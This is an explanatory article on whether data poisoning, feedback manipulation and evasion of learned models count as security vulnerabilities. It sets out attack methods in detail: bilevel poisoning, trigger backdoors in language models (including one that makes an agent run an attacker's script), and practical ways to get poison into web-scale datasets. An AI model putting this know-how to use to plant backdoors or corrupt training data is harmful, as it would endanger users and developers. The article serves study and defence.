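# Data poisoning and model evasion: security vulnerabilities or normal operation of a learned model?

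## What a security vulnerability is, and how a learned model gets its behaviour

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on computer systems that learn their behaviour from data. An attacker can plant examples in a model's training data (training-data poisoning), steer a system that keeps learning in use by sending it many inputs or ratings through its ordinary interface (repeated-input manipulation), or craft an input that a finished model misjudges (evasion). None of these attacks requires a mistake in the program's code. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) follows a survey of the field in dating the earliest published attack on a learning algorithm to 2004.

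Specialists disagree about whether susceptibility to data poisoning and model evasion is a security vulnerability. Some say it is, because it lets an attacker violate a security policy, whatever the cause. Others say a susceptible model is working normally, because it applies what it learned and has no vulnerability of its own. The label matters in practice because vendors and public databases treat a vulnerability differently from a known limit of a product.

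### One spam filter, four attacks

For example, an e-mail provider might run a spam filter that gives every incoming message a score and moves those with high scores to a junk folder. Once a week, the provider retrains the filter on recent mail and on reports from users, who can press a "not spam" button when the filter has made a mistake.

One attacker finds a memory error in the filter's code, which copies each attachment's name into a fixed-size block of memory without checking the name's length. A message with a very long attachment name therefore makes the program write past the end of the block. With some skill, the attacker can use the overwritten memory to run commands on the mail server.

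Another attacker poisons the training mail by sending spam full of ordinary business words. When the provider trains the filter on these messages as spam, it learns to treat those words as signs of spam and starts to junk genuine emails. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley did this in 2008 to SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. Controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless.

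A spammer with many accounts can also repeatedly report spam as "not spam" until the filter's boundary moves. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), who led Google's anti-abuse research, counted at least four large attempts of this kind on Gmail between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

The last attacker rewords the message without changing the filter. In a test described in *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024), Gmail's filter classified 96.83% of a set of e-mails correctly. After a language model rewrote the phishing messages, the filter's accuracy fell to 88.00% in the harder of two conditions. The accuracy of SpamAssassin, an open-source filter, fell from 95.83% to 86.50%.

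### What counts as a vulnerability

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has long coordinated the handling of software flaws. It defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. The possible causes it lists include software defects, configuration and design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems, and changes in the environment.

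A security policy is a written or implied statement of what a system must and must not allow. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives several definitions, including a set of rules governing all security-relevant behaviour of a system. The word "implicit" in CERT/CC's definition matters because it covers rules that were never written down. The e-mail provider may never have written that strangers must not decide which mail its users see, but most people would take that rule for granted, and all four attackers break it. The provider might equally have a policy that tolerates a certain share of missed spam, in which case one reworded message in the inbox would not violate the policy.

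CERT/CC's guide also describes a vulnerability more loosely, as an "undesirable, exploitable, and likely unintended feature" that lets attackers do things they otherwise could not. Unlike the formal definition, this description refers to intent, though the word "likely" means that a vulnerability need not be unintended.

Security policies usually protect three properties, listed in the glossary under NIST's *security* entry. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see information. Integrity means that nobody can improperly change or destroy it. Availability means that authorised users get timely and reliable access. The memory error threatens all three, since an attacker who controls the server can read, alter or delete the mail on it. The terms apply less directly to a learned filter. Nelson and colleagues call it an integrity violation when spam gets through and an availability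 violation when the filter blocks legitimate mail.

A vulnerability can be remediated, which removes it, or mitigated, which reduces its impact but leaves it in place. CERT/CC's *Analysis and Remediation* describes how software is usually fixed. Developers isolate the fault, change the code, test the change, then package and distribute the new version. According to the same guidance, mitigation is at best a temporary answer in nearly all cases. Spring and colleagues give network segmentation and input filtering as examples of mitigation, and they count retiring the vulnerable system as remediation.

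Two public catalogues record vulnerabilities and weaknesses. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability one record with its own identifier. The CVE Program's *About CVE* page explains that this lets professionals be sure they are discussing the same issue. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of weakness, which MITRE's *About CWE* defines as conditions that could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities under certain circumstances. The filter's memory error would be an instance of CWE-787, "Out-of-bounds Write", which OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* entry gives as an example. Once public, the error in that product could receive a CVE identifier.

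Whether something is a vulnerability also depends on where people use it. Spring and colleagues, crediting their co-author Householder, point out that buildings had no aeroplane-related vulnerabilities before the aeroplane was invented. Likewise, stickers on stop signs were no threat to image classifiers until cars began to use those classifiers to steer. If the provider ran a copy of its live mail filter on a closed archive of old mail, the copy would have the same parameters, but no spammer could reach it to exploit them.

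### How training produces the filter

In an old-fashioned spam filter, a programmer writes the rules, such as junking any message that contains a certain phrase or comes from a certain address. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) contrasts these with modern filters, which derive new detection rules from incoming messages. Modern filters derive these rules by numerical optimisation.

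A learned model's behaviour starts with examples. Hazan (2019), in *Lecture Notes*, uses spam to show the simplest arrangement. Each e-mail becomes a list with one position for every word in the language, containing a one if the word appears in the message and a zero if it does not. This representation is crude because it leaves out word order and context, though richer ones exist. Each e-mail also has a label, spam or not spam.

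The model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, the parameters. Write $x$ for an e-mail, $y$ for its label, $\phi$ for the parameters and $f_\phi(x)$ for the score that the formula assigns. A loss function $L(y, f_\phi(x))$ measures how wrong the score is; a common choice is the squared difference $(y - f_\phi(x))^2$. The ideal, as Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, set it out, is to find the parameters with the lowest expected loss, or risk:

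$$\min_{\phi} R(\phi), \qquad R(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}\left[L(y, f_\phi(x))\right] = \int L(y, f_\phi(x))\, p(x,y)\, dx\, dy$$

Here $p(x,y)$ is the probability of meeting a given e-mail with a given label. Nobody knows that distribution. Developers have only a sample of $n$ past e-mails, so they minimise the average loss on the sample instead:

$$R_{\text{emp}}(\phi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i, f_\phi(x_i))$$

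The usual method is gradient descent. The computer works out in which direction a small change of the parameters would increase the loss fastest, moves them a little the opposite way, and repeats:

$$\phi^{t+1} = \phi^{t} - \lambda \nabla_\phi R_{\text{emp}}(\phi^{t})$$

The learning rate $\lambda$ sets the size of the step.

For example, suppose a message's score is the sum of the weights of its words, and the label for spam is 1. A spam message of three different words currently scores 0.2, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. With squared loss, and this message as the whole training set, one step of the formula adds 2 × 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16 to the weight of each of the three words and leaves all other weights unchanged. The message now scores 0.68. Any innocent words in the message gain weight too, so other messages that contain them also score higher.

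Not every learned filter uses gradient descent. SpamBayes computes a score for each word from the training messages that contain it, then combines the scores of the most significant words in a new message. With either method, programmers write the formula and the training procedure, but they don't write the rule for how much "invoice" or "meeting" counts. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, describe a model's decision logic as inferred by an algorithm rather than explicitly encoded by a developer. To change that logic, developers have to change the training data or settings and train the model again.

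Duarte and colleagues state the standard assumption that the training examples are independent draws from the distribution $p(x,y)$. A low expected loss then means that the filter makes few or small errors on average over typical mail. A poisoner breaks the assumption by tampering with the training examples. Someone who rewords a message to evade the filter chooses the wording because the filter gets it wrong, so a low average loss over typical mail is little evidence that the filter will classify that message correctly.

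### The memory error beside the learned effects

| | Memory error | Poisoned training mail | False "not spam" reports | Reworded message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weakness lies | A few lines of code | The parameters, and the practice of training on strangers' mail | The parameters, and the trust placed in user reports | The parameters, even after training on honest mail |
| Access the attacker needs | Sending one message | Sending mail that enters the training set | Many accounts with a working button | Sending one message; test accounts help |
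| Is a rule of the code broken? | Yes, the program writes outside its block of memory | No | No | No |
| Can others reproduce the result? | Yes, on copies of the same version | As a rate, given similar data and settings | Rarely outside the provider | Yes, while the parameters stay the same |
| What a repair would be | A length check, sent out as a patch | Removing the mail and retraining | Discounting suspect reports and retraining | Retraining on reworded examples, with no single line to correct |

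The four attacks differ little in the access they require. Three of the attackers only send e-mail, which a mail server exists to receive, and the fourth presses a button that the provider gives users. But exploiting the memory error takes one message, while Nelson and colleagues needed about a hundred in a training set of 10,000.

The third row shows the sharpest contrast. When the program writes past its block of memory, it breaks the rules of its programming language. In the other cases, every instruction runs as its author intended, from the training loop to the final comparison of a score with a threshold.

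Reproducibility matters because the people who handle vulnerability reports have to check them first. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, CERT/CC's guide to coordinated vulnerability disclosure, warns that some reports describe a problem in too little detail for anyone to reproduce it. Learned effects can sometimes be reproduced. Nelson and colleagues repeated their main attack on ten different splits of the data and found so little variation that they left the error bars off their graphs. Often, though, the result they could reproduce was a rate. In one series, adding 100 attack e-mails to a mailbox of 5,000 made the filter misjudge the targeted message 32% of the time. The effect of false reports on a live service is even harder to reproduce, because it depends on what every other user reported that week, and only the provider has those records.

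Security practice recognises weaknesses in places other than a line of code. Spring and colleagues distinguish vulnerabilities of configuration, implementation, protocol and algorithm. Algorithm vulnerabilities have mostly been a concern of cryptography, where a broken cipher or hash function weakens every program that uses it. The memory error is an implementation vulnerability. The learned effects fit the implementation level badly, and Spring and colleagues consider both the learning algorithm and the trained model as possible locations of the flaw.

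### Ordinary bugs in machine-learning software

Machine-learning systems are also software and have the usual bugs. Nobody disputes that the exploitable ones are vulnerabilities. Spring and colleagues cite a buffer overflow in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, which received the identifier CVE-2018-10055. The existing procedures handled it without difficulty.

In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) searched for such bugs using fuzzing, which feeds a program thousands of mutated inputs and records the crashes. They altered the programs under test so that a wrong answer would also register as a crash. They found seven bugs: three in the computer-vision library OpenCV, two in the malware-analysis tool Malheur, and one each in Scikit-Learn and in libarchive, which Malheur uses to unpack files. Three received CVE identifiers, including two OpenCV errors that corrupted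 memory when the program released a block it had set aside for an image.

One of their findings shows why it is hard to classify an attack by its result. The fuzzer produced an image in which a person clearly sees a face but OpenCV detects none. The cause was a bug in the image-rendering code, so the detector never received the image that a person sees, but from the outside the failure looks exactly like evasion. Distinguishing such a bug from evasion requires inspecting the system's internals, which an outside reporter may not be able to do.

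The categories also combine in practice. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that an ordinary code-injection flaw can let an attacker control what reaches a model, and so attack the model itself.

### The NIST classification

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote the field's standard taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, for NIST. It sorts attacks by the type of system (predictive, like the spam filter, or generative, like a chatbot), the stage of the system's life at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

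Poisoning happens during training and evasion during deployment. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, so the attacker needs control over both the training data and the later input. Attackers aim to break availability, integrity or privacy. With generative systems, they may also seek misuse by trying to get around the restrictions that developers have imposed. Attackers may have full knowledge of the system (a white-box attack), little more than the interface that everyone uses (a black-box attack), or something in between.

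The taxonomy's index has no separate class for repeated-input manipulation. False "not spam" reports come under poisoning because they become training data, and Bursztein classifies them the same way. The taxonomy omits the memory error because Vassilev and colleagues leave traditional attacks to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. They also exclude design flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. Their subject therefore includes a filter that junks a birthday card because somebody poisoned its training mail, but not one that junks the card by mistake.

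### Two meanings of "works as designed"

NIST defines an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a system "misperform against its intended objectives". Someone defending the provider's filter could reply that it performed perfectly. It could be right to say both that the filter misperformed and that it worked as designed, because "works as designed" has two meanings.

Normal operation can mean that the program computes what its parameters specify. A spam message reworded to evade a filter still gets the score that the weights of its words add up to, so in this sense the filter worked normally. Normal operation can also mean that the system does what its owners deployed it to do, which is to keep spam out of the inbox and let other mail in. The filter failed in this second sense because it let the spam through.

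Whether the memory error fails on both counts depends on what one takes as the specification. The processor correctly executes each instruction of the faulty program, even as the program overwrites memory. Engineers call the program broken because they judge it by a standard outside the compiled code, either the rules of the programming language or the programmer's plan. A learned filter also has outside standards, and they can conflict. One is the training objective, a low average loss, which a filter can meet easily while still letting a particular reworded message through. The other is the purpose of the deployment, which the provider may never have written down in detail.

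Poisoning also complicates the first meaning. The poisoned filter still computes what its parameters specify, but an outsider influenced those parameters, and the provider would have rejected the outsider's mail if it had known where the mail came from.

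## How poisoned training data changes a model

A spam filter far simpler than any real one shows how a stranger's mail can change a model's parameters. The filter scores each message and junks those that score above a threshold, which is its only parameter. Training sets the threshold midway between the average scores of legitimate messages and spam. The provider has 100 legitimate messages that average 2 and 100 spam messages that average 8, so the threshold is 5. Then an attacker adds 25 messages to the training set, each with a score of 12 and the label "legitimate". The legitimate average rises to (100 × 2 + 25 × 12) / 125 = 4, and the threshold rises to (4 + 8) / 2 = 6. A spam message that scores 5.5, which the filter used to junk, now reaches the inbox.

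The training code computed the averages correctly and put the threshold where its author intended. A reviewer could still criticize the design, rather than the code, for using averages, since one extreme value can move an average a long way. For example, a single message with a score of 104 and the label "legitimate" would also have let the 5.5 message through.

The attack also works when every label is correct. Suppose the 25 extra messages are blatant spam with a score of 18, and the provider's staff label them as spam. The average spam score rises from 8 to 10, and the threshold again moves to 6. An auditor who checked every label in the training set would find no errors.

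### The attacker's optimisation problem

To choose those messages, the attacker had to work out what training would do with them. Researchers write this as a two-level, or bilevel, optimisation problem. Let $D$ be the honest training set, $P$ the poison, and $L$ the provider's loss function:

$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} A\big(\hat{\phi}(P)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat{\phi}(P) \in \arg\min_{\phi} \frac{1}{|D \cup P|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D \cup P} L(y, f_\phi(x))$$

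The right-hand side is ordinary training on a set that includes the poison. On the left, the attacker chooses among the sets of examples $\mathcal{P}$ that they can insert. $A$ is the attacker's loss, which is low when the trained model does what the attacker wants.

One can solve the inner problem by hand for the threshold filter. If an attacker adds $m$ messages that score 12 and are labeled "legitimate", training sets the threshold at $5 + 5m/(100+m)$. An attacker who only wants the message that scores 5.5 to pass therefore needs 12 added messages, not 25.

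*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) explains that early attacks on classical models required an exact solution to the inner problem of training the model on the poisoned data. No such solution is available for neural networks. Attackers can approximate it by running several steps of gradient descent, then working backwards through those steps to see how a change in the poison would have changed the result. They also need their own data to develop the attack. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), the attacker adds the poison to one data set, trains a stand-in model on it, and measures the damage on another data set.

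Different choices of $A$ give different attacks. An attacker who wants to ruin the model makes $A$ the negative of its average loss on clean data, so that minimising $A$ maximises the errors. The attack on SpamBayes with ordinary business words had this aim. An attacker who wants a particular message to receive a particular label makes $A$ the loss on that message with that label, and can leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. For a backdoor, $A$ covers any input that contains the trigger, usually with the added condition that the model behaves normally on inputs without it.

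Poisoning attacks with the same aim can treat labels differently. *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (2019) describes poison with arbitrary labels, and also poison made by altering genuine images, with a limit on how much each image may change so that the poison evades detection. Vassilev and colleagues list "clean-label" poisoning and "clean-label" backdoors as separate attack types.

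### A limit on every learning algorithm

A provider could blunt the attack on the threshold by using medians instead of averages. But no learning procedure resists all poison. The classic result comes from Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, published in 1993. In their model each training example is honest with probability $1-\eta$, and with probability $\eta$ an adversary substitutes anything they like. The adversary knows the true rule and the internal state of the learner. The learner must find a rule that misjudges less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the positive examples and less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the negative ones, whatever distribution the examples come from. For almost any class of rules, this is possible only if

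$$\eta < \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

So 90% accuracy requires that fewer than about 9% of the examples be malicious.

The proof constructs two worlds that the learner cannot tell apart. In a mail example, most legitimate messages in both worlds are personal letters and most spam is lottery offers. In the first world, invoices are legitimate and make up a share $\varepsilon$ of legitimate mail, while newsletters are spam and make up a share $\varepsilon$ of spam. In the second, invoices and newsletters swap roles. The attacker inserts newsletters labelled legitimate and invoices labelled spam in the first world, and does the reverse in the second. When $\eta = \varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, the mislabelled invoices and newsletters are as common as the correctly labelled ones, because $(1-\eta)\varepsilon = \eta$. The training data then look the same in both worlds, so whatever the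 learner concludes about invoices and newsletters is wrong in one of them, even with more mail of the same mixture or a faster computer.

The theorem shows that no algorithm can guarantee, for every distribution, an error rate below roughly the corrupted share of the data. The harm depends on somebody choosing the errors. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) contrasts this limit with random mislabelling, under which many efficient algorithms can still reach arbitrarily high accuracy as long as the share of wrong labels stays below one half by some margin.

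Kearns and Li also proved that learning from slightly corrupted data can succeed. For finite classes of rules, a rule that nearly minimises its disagreements with a large enough sample will meet the accuracy target when $\eta$ is below $\varepsilon/4$, although finding such a rule can take impractically long. If a ten-thousandth of the mail is poison, their lower bound on the error rate is only about a ten-thousandth. These results offer little protection against a backdoor, because they concern error over typical mail, which never contains the trigger. A filter could meet any accuracy target of this kind and still pass every spam message that contains the trigger.

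### Planting a backdoor

An attacker can poison the filter that scores a message by adding up the weights of its words. The attacker picks a trigger that ordinary mail never contains, such as the made-up word "quorvex", adds it to some spam, and gets those messages into the training set with the label "legitimate". On each of them, gradient descent lowers the weight of every word, including "lottery" and "quorvex". Correctly labeled spam raises the weight of "lottery" again, but no other training message contains "quorvex", so its weight falls far below zero over many steps. The training procedure treats "quorvex" like any other word that predicts the label. The provider's tests on ordinary mail give much the same results as before.

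A backdoor is harder to plant when the poisoned examples are correctly labelled. If the attacker puts "quorvex" into legitimate messages, the other words already bring the score close to the right value, so the error is close to zero and training barely changes the trigger's weight. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with images, where the model can fit a correctly labelled picture from its natural features and ignore the trigger. Earlier researchers got round this by weakening the natural features so that the model had to rely on the trigger.

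### Two hundred and fifty documents

During pretraining, large language models learn to predict text from enormous collections of web pages. Researchers used to express the amount of poison needed at this stage as a percentage of the data, which made large models look safe. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of a 260-billion-token training set would have to supply 260 million tokens (words or parts of words).

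In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether the success of a poisoning attack depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for making good use of computing power. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, placed at random. The researchers repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

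A poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. Souly and colleagues intended a harmless behaviour, in which the model would produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They measured the gibberish by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable, and considered a rise of 50 a successful attack.

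The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, with perplexity rising by more than 200 by the end of training, even though the largest model trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the poison was 0.00016% of the training tokens. The "quorvex" example suggests that the amount of clean text might matter so little because training on text without the trigger does not push the model to change what it does after the trigger. Souly and colleagues also mention that larger models learn from fewer examples.

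In their other tests too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage of the training data. They trained an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model further so that it would switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned a chat model, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, so that it would answer harmful requests followed by the trigger. Increasing the chat model's clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

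The figure of 250 documents applies to one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, but they did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

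### When clean data strengthens the poison

In November 2026 Clarke and colleagues reported that adding clean data can make poisoned data take effect. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no German. A copy of the original model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added to the training data 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name, the copy gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still had no effect.

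This experiment relies on a language model's ability to pick up traits from another model's output, even output unrelated to the trait, if the two models started out identical. But the effect also appeared in a small classifier of handwritten digits, where that ability plays no part. The poison was 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. After training on these and on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched images of 0 to 4 raised that to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the kind of clean data mattered, not the amount.

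Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. In the poison, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael) always occur together, so the data cannot show which of them goes with German. Training prefers small changes to the parameters, and it takes a smaller change to tie German to the task, which dominates the example, than to a single name. Clean examples of the same task in English rule that out and leave the trigger as the only explanation. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the share of the trait that the trigger brings out is

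$$\frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

where $q$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, and $a$ and $c$ measure how strongly training resists tying the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the constants that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration ($a = 50$, $c = 1{,}500$), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean ones gives 0.76.

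The formula fits the overall pattern of the results but not all of them. One model also learned to answer Michael in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, which the formula cannot explain. Apart from the digit classifier, the experiments fine-tuned two small language models, and nobody has shown the effect in pretraining. Still, the experiments show that a developer cannot always tell whether a batch of data is harmless by training on that batch alone.

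### Whether the backdoor survives later training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues took up two questions that the 250-document study had left open. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then trained them, on clean data only, to work as agents that run commands on a user's computer. The planted behaviour was dangerous this time, because the trigger was meant to make the agent download a script from the attacker's address and run it. The most effective trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear on a real machine without any action by the attacker.

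With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 92.7% of prompts with such a path. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts worked. The rate was 51.9% for the mid-sized model and 13.1% for the smallest. Without the trigger, the command almost never appeared, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests. The 92.7% rate came from poisoned documents that stated the rule as a fact, such as a programmer's note on a routine repair. Mock conversations that acted out the behaviour reached only 3.2%.

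But 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. In a single run with a rarer trigger and only 2,500 documents, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. The 250-document figure therefore doesn't apply to this kind of behaviour, at least in models this small.

In other experiments, the effects of poisoning faded after clean training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor planted by corrupting about 90 examples, 2% of those that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The trigger worked more than 90% of the time until clean training on human preferences deactivated it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) poisoned pretraining data to make models favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. This shifted a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preferences by 19 percentage points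 after pretraining but by only 2.6 after clean fine-tuning. Larger models kept less of the effect than smaller ones, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues saw.

These results may be compatible. One untested explanation is that training a model to refuse harmful requests directly counteracts a backdoor that makes it comply, while clean training data contain little to contradict a false rule about one kind of file path.

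### Getting poison into a web-scale dataset

All of these experimenters poisoned the training data themselves. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could do it. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. When the domain behind an address expires, anyone can buy it and serve a different picture. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list hundreds of millions of images. In a simulation, replacing 1,000 of some 400 million images was enough to make a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

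Carlini and colleagues' other attack used Wikipedia, which publishes regular snapshots of its articles. The snapshot process copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can make a false edit minutes before the article is copied. The edit then stays in the snapshot even after volunteers revert it on the live site. They also searched two image collections for signs that anyone had already used the expired-domain attack, and found none.

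Six of the ten datasets they studied have since adopted their proposed remedy, a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of each file) that shows whether an image is still the original. But three large collections released after the paper's first version had no such hashes. Researchers have also studied ordinary web pages, which supply most of the text for language models. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a stranger's comment would end up in training data. They detected comment sections on 3.4% of pages in a sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the comments they inserted into stored copies of such pages, and 5.5% of those passed a standard set of quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives the share of all pages on which an inserted comment would reach the training data, about 0.13%.

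At that rate, an attacker who tried pages at random would need about 190,000 attempts to place 250 poisoned documents. One who tried only pages with working comment sections would need about 6,300 comments, if the crawler visits those pages. Both numbers are rough because Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, where spam protection would stop some comments, and their comments averaged under 40 words, while the documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens.

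Deliberately poisoned data is also already online. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, traced the output of tools that opponents of AI run openly on their own websites. Some trap crawlers in endless mazes of machine-made text, and one, Poison Fountain, serves plausible code and prose with deliberate mistakes. Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three such sites in the first half of 2026, though only 14 came from Poison Fountain. One page from a maze had reached FineWeb, a cleaned dataset for pretraining. The cleaning steps check form rather than correctness. Two thirds of Poison Fountain's code was defective, yet 93.6% of its code passed the filters of a well-known code dataset, compared with 95.0% of real code. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on this material, so its effect on models is unknown.

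### Break-ins and open posting

Some poisoning requires unauthorized access. To alter the examples that teach a model to refuse, an outsider would normally have to break into the developer's storage or corrupt a contractor who writes the examples. Either act violates an access rule that existed before anyone trained a model, and investigators can look for a stolen password or an unpatched server. Security teams already know how to handle that part of the incident, whether or not they call the changed model a vulnerability.

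Poisoning training data through the open web doesn't require breaking into a system. The person who runs Poison Fountain publishes text on their own site, where crawlers collect it. A commenter uses a form that the site offers to everyone. They may breach a site's terms of use, but they do so without bypassing access controls, and the developer's own software adds the text to the training set.

The expired domains fall in between. Buying one is an ordinary purchase, but the attack works only because the downloading software accepts whatever the address now serves as if it were the original image. The missing integrity check is a familiar weakness, and it lies in the collection process rather than in the model. The usual fix is to compare each download with a hash of the original, but this would not catch a poisoned comment that was already on the page when the crawler first stored it.

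## How repeated inputs steer systems that keep learning

A system that keeps learning in use is easier to manipulate than one trained on a fixed dataset. Its operators feed new messages, ratings or votes back into training, either immediately or in batches. The attacker can send some inputs, see how the system's behaviour changes, and choose the next inputs accordingly. With a fixed training set, the attacker has to guess in advance how the planted examples will affect the model.

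### A score that drifts

Suppose the e-mail provider's filter keeps a score $s$ for each sender, which starts at 0. The filter delivers the sender's mail to the inbox once the score passes 0.5. Every time a user reports on one of the sender's messages, the filter updates the score:

$$s_{\text{new}} = (1-r)\,s + r\,x$$

Here $x$ is 1 for a "not spam" report and 0 for a "spam" report, and $r$ sets how much the newest report counts. With $r = 0.01$, the new score is 99% old score and 1% newest report.

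If every report comes from a spammer pressing "not spam", the first report raises the score to 0.01 and the second to 0.0199, because each report closes 1% of the remaining distance to 1. After $n$ reports the score is $1 - 0.99^n$, which passes 0.5 at the 69th report.

Reports from honest users lower the score. If the spammer supplies a share $p$ of the reports and everyone else reports spam, the expected score after $n$ reports is $p(1 - 0.99^n)$, which climbs towards $p$. With 30% of the reports coming from the spammer, the expected score levels off at 0.3 and never crosses the 0.5 threshold. The actual score varies around that value by about 0.03, so it is very unlikely to reach 0.5 by chance. With 60% coming from the spammer, the expected score crosses the threshold after about 179 reports, of which about 107 are the spammer's.

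These averages assume that spam and honest reports arrive well mixed. A spammer who files 69 reports overnight, while honest users sleep, pushes the score past the 0.5 threshold, even if honest users file 161 reports the next day and the spammer's share of all reports is only 30%. The first honest report in the morning would bring the score back below 0.5. After 138 overnight reports, though, the score would be 0.75, and it would take 41 honest reports to bring it below the threshold.

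As with the poisoned training mail, every one of these changes is an update that the provider built the filter to make.

### When the attacker has to look normal

Some systems learn only from inputs they already accept, so an attacker can't simply send extreme ones. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) studied one such system, a detector of attacks in network traffic. It treats each request as a point in space, tracks the centre of normal traffic, and raises an alarm for any point more than a fixed radius from that centre. In one version, the centre moves by the same rule as the sender's score, with $r = 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of requests the detector's memory covers.

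The attacker wants a distant target point to pass as normal. The best method is to send a point just inside the edge of the accepted region, on the side nearest the target. This shifts the centre and the accepted region by $1/n$ of the radius, and the attacker repeats the step from the new edge. An attacker who controls all the traffic moves the centre by $i/n$ radii with $i$ points.

If the detector instead averages all the data it has ever seen, each new point can move the centre less than the one before, and $i$ points move it by at most $\ln(1 + i/n)$ radii, where $n$ is now the number of points it started with. For $n = 1{,}000$, moving the centre by five radii takes 5,000 points if the detector discards old data and more than 147,000 if it keeps everything. But a detector that keeps everything also adjusts very slowly to changes in legitimate traffic, which operators use continuous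 learning to track.

Kloft and Laskov also analysed an attacker who supplies only a share $\nu$ of the traffic. The expected shift then levels off at $\nu/(1-\nu)$ radii, or 0.43 radii for a share of 30%. This is more than the 0.3 for the sender's score because the attacker's points move outwards with the centre, while a report can never exceed 1. The formula assumes that the detector learns from all honest traffic, even traffic that falls outside the drifting region. Kloft and Laskov called this assumption artificial and later dropped it.

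### Campaigns against filters and ratings

The false "not spam" reports against Gmail follow the same pattern as the sender's score. Google could see the surges of reports directly, and Bursztein attributes such campaigns to some of the most advanced spammer groups. He calls the surges attempts and doesn't say whether any moved the filter's boundary. Vassilev and colleagues also describe large campaigns against Gmail, but date them to about 2016 rather than the winter of 2017–18, so they may mean an earlier wave, or one of the dates may be wrong. They also describe a case involving VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. Someone submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family through a sharing platform so that the service would misclassify the family.

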